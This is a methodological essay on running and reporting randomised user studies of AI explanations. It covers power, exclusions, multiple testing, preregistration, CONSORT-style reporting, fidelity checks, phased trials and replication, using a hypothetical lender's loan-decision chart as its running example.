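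Sometimes the sample size is the number of explanations, not the number of participants. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed quality scores with people's ratings, using 25 or 30 explanations from each dataset. With samples of this size, which more raters would not have increased, it could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5. The researchers argue that a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. This is a sensible way to justify a sample size, but it doesn't address correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, which the study could not reliably detect.

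Having too few people in a study is just as serious a problem. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design for human evaluations at a leading language-technology conference in 2019 was three people rating 100 items. For most of the datasets the paper examined, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

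### When exclusions happen

Researchers usually remove some participants, such as those who fail an attention check. Removing them after assignment can make the arms different if the arm could have affected who was removed.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 335 people in their main study and excluded another 165, a third of the total, for failing comprehension questions. The questions followed a tutorial and differed between importance scores and signed scores, which implies that the researchers assigned people to arms before excluding them. Someone who couldn't read a signed-score chart would have been excluded from that arm, but might have stayed in the arm without explanations. The study may therefore overstate how much the explanations would help people in general. Asking all participants the same questions before assignment would have avoided this problem, and reporting the exclusions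 in each arm would show how serious it was.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) studied explanations for a heart-disease model by asking people with healthcare backgrounds to use both a chatbot and a dashboard. Ten people completed the online questionnaire, but the researchers excluded five because their answers showed signs of improper AI help or of having been given only for the €25 reward.

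Each person had used both interfaces, so the chatbot and the dashboard were still tested on the same people after the exclusions. However, the number of people left was odd, so they couldn't be split equally between the two orders of use. A bigger concern is that the researchers identified the suspect answers after collecting them, when such judgements can depend on what the answers say. Barbu and colleagues sensibly treat the study as exploratory and draw no statistical conclusions. A larger trial would need a written rule for spotting AI-generated answers, applied by someone who can't see which interface the answers concern.

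By contrast, Xuan and colleagues excluded only four of 320 people for failing two attention checks, which is too few to change their main results.

### Analysing everyone assigned

The safest main analysis keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to, even if they ignored the explanation. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat. Suppose the chart adds 5 points for people who read it, but 20% of the chart arm never open it. The arm's average then rises by 4 points. The 4-point effect is the relevant one for a lender deciding whether to send out the chart, because some real applicants will ignore it too. Detecting a 4-point effect takes 221 people per arm, compared with 142 for a 5-point effect.

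The lender may also want to know how much the chart helps people who read it. It can estimate this by dividing the effect of being offered the chart by the share who read it, 4/0.8 = 5. This works if nobody in the comparator arm sees the chart and if being offered the chart makes no difference to people who don't read it. Comparing readers with the whole comparator arm would bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

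People who leave before the test have no score to analyse. Under CONSORT (2025), medicine's reporting standard, researchers should say how they handled missing data. Excluding people who left assumes that they would have scored like those who stayed. Multiple imputation makes a weaker assumption. It fills each gap with several plausible scores based on measurements such as the pretest, and includes the variation between those scores in the uncertainty of the result. It can't correct for unmeasured reasons for leaving.

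The lender can check how low the scores of the people who left would have to be to remove the effect. Suppose one in ten people leave the chart arm, those who remain average 70, and the comparator arm loses nobody and averages 65. If the people who left would have averaged 50, the chart arm's true average is 68 and the effect is 3 points, not 5. For the effect to vanish, they would have had to average 20, far below what guessing would give on two-option questions. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the chart helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

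### Several outcomes

Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in m tests at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 23% for five outcomes and 40% for ten. Outcomes in a real trial are usually correlated, which makes the risk somewhat smaller.

A single primary outcome avoids most of the problem. For a family of secondary outcomes, the lender can use the Holm method, as the 2026 study of sepsis advice did for its tests of how far clinicians followed the AI. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure:

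| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when wrong | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Time per application | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Self-rated understanding | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| Trust | 0.200 | Not tested | No |

The correction increases the required sample size. To keep 80% power to detect a 5-point effect at the strictest threshold, 0.0125, the lender would need 201 people per arm.

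When a trial tests two audiences, the need to correct for multiple testing depends on the claim. If the lender will call the chart a success when it helps either officers or applicants, the trial has two chances of a false positive, and the lender should correct for them. If the lender requires a significant benefit for both, no correction is needed, but a trial with 80% power for each audience has only about a 64% chance of succeeding with both.

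### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result can mean that the explanation does nothing or that the trial was too small. The confidence interval usually shows which. With 5 points as the smallest worthwhile effect, the lender could read its results like this:

| 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 points | The chart helps enough to be worthwhile |
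| 1 to 4 points | The chart helps, but too little to matter |
| −3 to 3 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −3 to 9 points | Inconclusive |

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* treats a result as inconclusive if its confidence interval contains both zero and the smallest important effect. The second row shows the opposite problem, also mentioned by Peters and Carman, where a very large sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. CONSORT calls for reporting both the size of an effect and its precision, so readers can judge for themselves.

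An equivalence test formally checks the conclusion in the third row. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, here 5 points either way, and tests whether the effect is above −5 and whether it is below 5. If both tests are significant, the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Even if the chart truly has no effect, the lender needs about 155 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within the margin. To show that the effects on officers and applicants are within 5 points of each other, it needs about 310 in each of the four cells, so showing that an explanation works equally well for both groups takes at least as large a sample as showing that it doesn't.

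Eidt and Feldhus made a claim of this kind when they suggested that their system had reduced barriers for novices. It rested on a non-significant correlation of 0.30 between experience and score among 18 students (p = 0.23). The first step towards an approximate confidence interval is to put the correlation on a scale where its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + 0.30)/(1 − 0.30)] = 0.31, with a standard error of 1/√(18 − 3) = 0.26

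Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.20 to 0.82, which converts back to correlations from −0.19 to 0.67. Experience might therefore have had no bearing on the scores or been one of their best predictors.

Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 students. Showing that the true correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.2 takes about 210, even if it is zero. A larger sample alone would not have been enough here, because the test was also too easy.

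## Registration, reporting and the limits of the medical model

The lender could choose among three ways to score the comprehension test, two rules for excluding careless participants and two sets of covariates, which gives 12 defensible analyses of the same data. If it runs them all and publishes the most favourable result, even a useless chart has much more than a 5% chance of appearing to work. Readers can't detect this unless they know which analysis the lender had planned.

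### Registering the plan

Preregistering a study creates a public, dated record of its hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before data collection. Drug trials use official registries, while researchers who study explanations often use websites such as AsPredicted. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the record includes the variables, the hypotheses, the rules for excluding data and the planned number of participants.

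The registered prediction has to be specific. "The chart will improve comprehension" would still allow any of the 12 analyses. The lender could instead write that applicants who see the chart will average higher on the ten questions than applicants who see only the score and decision, and that the analysis will adjust for graph-reading skill and include everyone assigned to either group. If it later notices that self-employed applicants gained the most, it can report that as something for another study to test.

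Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. None was preregistered, and 29 reported no statistical test. Some researchers have since preregistered their studies, as Kayser and colleagues did with their 2024 study of chest X-rays.

A preregistration may fit on a page, but a protocol sets out the full plan. Medicine's standard for protocols, the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025), has 34 items and a diagram of when participants enrol, receive the intervention and take each test. A diagram for the loan trial would show the graph-reading test before assignment and the officers' decisions before the comprehension test. A reviewer could then catch a mistake in the order before it affected anyone.

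SPIRIT 2025 also has a new item on involving patients and the public in trial design. The lender could ask a few rejected applicants what they most wanted to know, and write test questions about that.

### Reporting what happened

CONSORT covers the report of a finished trial. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 items, after a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. Several of the new items concern matters that explanation studies often leave out, such as how researchers looked for harms, what participants actually received and who was in each analysis. For the loan trial, the most important items might look like this:

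| CONSORT topic | What the lender would report |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who could take part, and how the lender checked that applicants had never worked in lending |
| Intervention and comparator | Every screen in both arms, with the reading instructions and time limits |
| Primary outcome | Average final score on the ten questions, straight after the last application |
| Changes after the start | "On day 9 we corrected the answer to question 7, before looking at results by arm" |
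| Harms | Highly confident wrong decisions, counted for every officer |
| Delivery | How many people opened the chart, and for how long |
| Who was analysed | Everyone assigned, in their original arm, with the method for missing scores |
| Participant flow | Numbers assigned, lost and analysed in each arm, with reasons |

The outcome needs more detail than researchers usually give. CONSORT divides it into the variable measured, the form used in the analysis, the method of combining participants' results, and the time point. "Comprehension", for example, could be analysed as a final score or a gain since the pretest, summarised as an average or a pass rate, and measured immediately or a month later.

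CONSORT also covers other care that patients receive during a trial. The closest equivalent here is probably help from a chatbot. If applicants in the comparator arm paste their refusals into a chatbot more often than those in the other arm, the two arms differ in more than the chart.

Participant flow is easiest to follow as a diagram or table. Suppose the lender assigns 284 applicants:

| | Chart | Comparator |
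|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 142 | 142 |
| Opened the chart | 114 | 0 |
| Left before the test | 14 | 5 |
| Took the test | 128 | 137 |
| In the main analysis, with missing scores imputed | 142 | 142 |

A report that mentioned only "265 participants" would omit that nearly three times as many people left the chart arm and that 28 people never opened the chart.

There is some evidence that CONSORT improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 items. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation, since careful journals may also be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

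A complete report can still describe a poor trial. Hopewell and colleagues warn in their explanatory guide that CONSORT is not a tool for scoring quality. A lender could follow every CONSORT item and still compare its chart with no AI at all, though the report would at least let readers see the problem.

### What an explanation study should add

A study of explanations needs some records beyond those of a drug trial, because "We showed participants SHAP explanations" describes a treatment much less precisely than a drug's chemical formula does.

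The lender should report the versions of the model and the explanation software, along with the software's settings. If a language model writes the rationales, the lender should also keep the instructions given to it and every text it produced, since the same instructions can produce different wording the next day.

Readers also need to know how accurate the AI was on the cases in the study and how accurate it is in normal use. Without both figures, they can't tell whether officers gained by following the AI more or by judging it better. The lender should also explain how it chose the cases, because a chart that works on 40 hand-picked applications may fail on ordinary ones.

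Screenshots take little effort to include and answer many questions about presentation. Babakov and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 papers showed the explanation, but 21 described the rest of the study's interface only in words. The layout of the questions, or a delay before the "next" button appears, can matter as much as the explanation's chart.

The last addition is fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. (In medical trials the same word means that staff delivered a treatment as intended.) Sokol and Vogt describe several ways to check it without participants. The lender could adapt three of them:

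1. Write a simple scoring formula by hand, run the explanation software on it, and check that the bars match the formula.
2. Change the facts with the longest bars in real applications, and check that the model's score moves more than when the facts with short bars change.
3. Scramble the model's internal parameters, and check that the chart changes too. A chart that stays the same can't be describing what the model learned.

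A counterfactual is easier to check than a written rationale, because the lender can enter the changed facts and see whether the model now approves the loan. A rationale such as "you missed a payment last spring" leaves out how much the missed payment mattered. The lender can remove the missed payment and see how the score changes, but it has to decide how big a change would justify calling the payment the main reason.

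### The guidelines for AI trials

Medicine has several guidelines for studies of AI tools. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, CONSORT-AI covers trial reports, and DECIDE-AI covers smaller, earlier studies. Neither CONSORT-AI nor DECIDE-AI has an item on explanations as such. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to give the AI's version, intended users and output, and to describe any analysis of its errors or justify not having done one.

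Several CONSORT-AI items cover how people interact with the AI. Researchers must state whether people helped to select or prepare the AI's input, and what expertise this took. They must also explain how the output contributed to decisions, and what skills and training users needed to understand it. For example, if a system gives the probability that a mole is cancerous, the report should state the probability at which doctors were meant to remove the mole.

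Liu and colleagues count heat maps as a kind of output, so under CONSORT-AI researchers who use one in a trial have to mention it. But they could meet every CONSORT-AI item without showing the map or checking whether it reflected the model.

Researchers have followed the CONSORT-AI guideline unevenly. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials and found that a typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT and CONSORT-AI items. All 65 met the items on the AI's output and its role in decisions. Only 20% met the item on stating the AI's version, 31% met the item on access to the full protocol, and 42% met the item on access to the AI or its code. These figures are upper limits, since the reviewers counted an item as met when it didn't apply.

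DECIDE-AI (2022) covers an earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. Its 27 items focus on safety and on human factors, meaning how people work with the system. The checklist, as reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, requires researchers to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care.

DECIDE-AI's developers considered an item on interpretability but left it out because a tool's clinical value may not depend on whether people can interpret its output. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* adds that they omitted trust because there is no commonly accepted measure of it. Both decisions make sense for trials of AI tools, but a trial of an explanation mainly tests whether people can interpret it, so researchers running such trials need a separate checklist.

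### A checklist for explanation studies

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* provides one, drawn from 97 papers with user studies:

| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Before | Define what you are measuring and use several questions for it. Include an arm without explanations and, when comparing explanations, one with random explanations. Keep any substitute task close to the real one. Interview experts, run a pilot and preregister. |
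| During | Follow a written script and avoid hinting at the answers you hope for. Recruit people who resemble the real users. Check attention and vary the order of conditions. |
| After | Check the assumptions behind each statistical test and the reliability of each scale. Compare what people said with what they did. Report the model and its settings, the participants, the exact conditions and the analysis. |

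The advice on comparators addresses a common weakness. When a study only compares explanations with each other, one will come out best even if none is better than no explanation. Babakov and colleagues found that 16 of their 42 studies evaluated a single explanation with no alternative, and that at most three compared an explanation with the AI's output alone.

The checklist is weaker on what happens once a study has begun. It has no entries for harms, participants lost from each arm or changes to the plan, so the lender would need CONSORT as well. It also omits fidelity, although the survey elsewhere recommends checking fidelity before any user study because researchers may otherwise be measuring only a placebo effect.

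### The quality of existing studies

In 2026 Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical-imaging studies and rated the risk of bias as low in eight (15.7%), moderate in 13 and high in 31. These counts add up to 52, so the reviewers seem to have counted one study twice.

The rating rules explain part of this poor result. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically counted as high risk, however carefully it was run, and one with 10 to 19 could do no better than moderate. The reviewers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. A small sample makes an estimate imprecise, but it doesn't bias it in the usual sense of pushing it in a particular direction.

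A low risk of bias also doesn't mean that a study could show whether explanations help. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions. Another randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation, but it had no arm without an explanation, and its participants were not experts. A third was the neurosurgeon study, in which the colour map always came last.

The reviewers found little research on harm. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered whether explanations might lead clinicians to accept wrong advice, and six tested it explicitly. Of those six, two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found they made decisions less safe, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 20 of the 22 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians found explanations useful reported a positive result.

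Poor reporting makes some studies unusable. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) included 82 user studies and excluded another 19, to which clinicians and patients had presumably also given their time, because the papers lacked necessary details.

### From interviews to a trial in use

Drug developers don't begin with a large trial. They test a compound in the laboratory, look for a safe dose, and gather early evidence that it works. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, propose similar phases for medical AI. All six were employees of IBM, which sold such systems, though they recommend that developers ideally shouldn't evaluate their own tools. Adapted to the loan chart, their phases might be:

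| Phase | What the lender does | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Discovery | Interviews applicants and officers, watches officers work, checks the model and the chart's fidelity | The chart is accurate and answers a question people have |
| 1. Usability | Asks small groups to use the chart on invented cases, and looks for misreadings and overtrust | People can read the chart, and the test is neither too easy nor too hard |
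| 2. Controlled test | Randomly assigns applicants and officers to the chart or a comparator, using past applications | Comprehension or decisions improve by a worthwhile amount |
| 3. Trial in use | Randomly assigns branches to use the chart on new applications | Officers make better lending decisions without serious harm |
| 4. Monitoring | Tracks errors, overrides and complaints after launch | The lender keeps checking, especially after the model changes |

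Phase 3 of the plan needs changing for explanations. Park and colleagues would compare decision-makers who have the AI with those who don't, but a trial of an explanation needs the AI in both arms.

Park and colleagues consider it critical to show improvement on intermediate measures before starting a large trial. Early phases also make a significant result in that trial more believable. Suppose that 5% of the charts designers think of help, and that a trial has 80% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. If 1,000 charts were tested, 40 would succeed because they work and about 24 by luck, so only 63% of the successful charts would help. If interviews and small tests first removed enough bad ideas to raise the share of helpful charts from 5% to 20%, that figure would rise to 89%.

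A full trial is premature if the lender expects to replace the model or redesign the chart before the results arrive. It is also premature if nobody has checked fidelity, or if too few officers are available for the trial to detect a plausible benefit. In these cases the money is better spent on more interviews, a better test or a joint study with other lenders.

Only a test in real use can show whether busy people ignore an explanation that they would study carefully in an experiment. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 physicians in a working emergency department used an AI with heat maps in real time. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

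### Whether results transfer

Critics of the medical model object that an explanation has no fixed effect for a trial to discover. Sokol and Vogt argue that its success depends on the audience, the task and the setting, and that realistic studies can produce very different results from simplified ones. For example, a chart that helps a loan officer in a quiet room might be useless to an applicant reading it on a bus.

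This is a good reason to doubt claims about explanations in general. It is a weaker objection to a trial of whether one chart helps one lender's officers, because researchers can run that trial in the relevant setting. They can also repeat a trial in several settings to see which findings hold.

Sokol and Vogt expect some results to transfer to new methods. They suggest that a new method for producing counterfactuals would need only technical checks, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals on people. That seems too optimistic. Counterfactuals improved people's predictions about drink-driving compared with plain descriptions, but did not clearly beat a simple grid of pictures in a study of an image classifier.

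*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* raises related doubts about medical trials. Many have unrepresentative participants, don't reflect ordinary practice or soon become outdated, and they take a lot of time and money. User studies that recruit students or online workers surely share the first two problems. Testing the chart in ordinary branches would reduce both problems but cost more.

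The paper argues that explanations can make trials more efficient, because developers use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. It doesn't propose abandoning trials. The argument is reasonable, but the paper gives no figures for its claim that developers discard "the vast majority of models" this way.

AI models also often change before a trial ends. If the lender retrains its model every three months and the trial takes eight, the model will have changed at least twice by the end. Drug trials don't have this problem because a tablet's formula stays the same for years. CONSORT-AI doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning while in use because they found no concrete examples in healthcare in 2020.

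The lender can freeze one version of the model for the whole trial and treat each update as a new question. If an update changes only the model's accuracy, the lender can combine the new accuracy with the agreement rates from the trial to roughly estimate the chart's effect. It should rerun the fidelity checks after every update, which takes hours instead of months. If the charts look different, for example because the model uses new facts, a small new test with officers is worthwhile. Results about how people read a bar chart should stay valid longer than results about a particular model's mistakes.

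### Persuasive but false explanations

A false explanation can do well in a trial. Suppose the lender's model refuses people largely because of their postcode, but the written explanation gives their income as the reason. Officers find this convincing and follow the model more often. Because the model is usually right, their accuracy rises, even if they have become worse at spotting its mistakes. The trial succeeds without anyone noticing that the model relies on postcode.

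A comprehension test may not reveal the problem either. If people in poorer postcodes also tend to have lower incomes, officers who believe the rationale will predict many of the model's decisions correctly. The rationale harms applicants who try to earn more and get refused again, and anyone trying to find out whether the model discriminates.

The lender therefore has to test fidelity separately, before the trial. Sokol and Vogt also distinguish an explanation's correctness from its effect on people. They consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one a waste of effort.

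Fidelity doesn't require every detail. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map, which distorts distances and directions but shows correctly where to change trains. Similarly, a chart could leave out a dozen facts that each moved the score by less than a point, but it would have to include the postcode.

A successful trial also doesn't show why an explanation worked. If the chart raises scores by five points, the cause might be its numbers, its layout or the extra time people spent reading, and a designer who wants to improve it needs to know which. Additional arms can separate some of these causes. Sokol and Vogt compare the task to software testing, where engineers check each component alone, then in combination, then within the whole program. The lender could check the chart's numbers by computer, compare several layouts in small studies, and run the expensive trial only on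 the complete chart.

### Validating the AI first

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that medicine should rely on thorough validation of the AI before explanations. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* recounts their view that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single case, because users often can't tell whether the explanation for that case makes sense.

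According to that paper, this depends on the data. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor doesn't know whether the AI recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But if an explanation names a patient's glucose level, she knows what it refers to and can compare it with her other information. A loan application is more like the glucose example. Even then, the doctor may not notice when a named feature is irrelevant, so a trial still has to test whether she does.

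Ghassemi and colleagues are right that validation should come before explanation in decision support. A chart can't make up for a model that predicts repayment badly, and the lender should discover that problem in phase 0. But validation only measures how often a model errs, so it can't identify which particular prediction is wrong or which facts counted against a rejected applicant.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording, from early on, how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, instead of waiting until the model's accuracy is established.

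### Replication

A single trial, however well reported, can be wrong by chance. Other researchers can check it by direct replication, which means repeating the trial with the same materials and new participants. They can also test the same idea with a different model or task. If the result then differs from the original, the original may have been due to chance, or the effect may depend on the model or task.

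The contradictory findings that Sokol and Vogt describe are mostly hard to interpret because the studies differ in their explanations, participants and tests. They therefore don't show how often an exact repeat would give the same result. Several of the clearer repeats come from the original researchers. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they reran their experiments on photographs of meals, and Lage and colleagues found similar patterns in two invented subject areas. Repeats by other teams would be stronger evidence, because a team that repeats its own study may also repeat its mistakes.

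Two trials of the same explanation can have different results even when the explanation works. If two identical trials each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one will find a significant effect. That chance rises to 44% when each trial has 32% power, as the lender's did when it tested for a five-point effect with only 40 officers per arm. If the arrows in the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues help non-radiologists exactly as much as estimated, an identical new study would have only about a 53% chance of a significant result.

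As with two audiences, comparing the estimates themselves is more informative. Suppose the chart raises scores by 5 points in one trial and by 1 point in a repeat of the same size. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.11). Together the trials suggest a gain of about 3 points, less than the 5 the lender wanted.

Repeating a study of an AI explanation also depends on having the AI, and companies withdraw old models. The lender can save every application, score, decision and chart that participants saw, remove personal details, and publish the rest with the study's questions and analysis code. Another team could then show new participants the same material years after the model was withdrawn.
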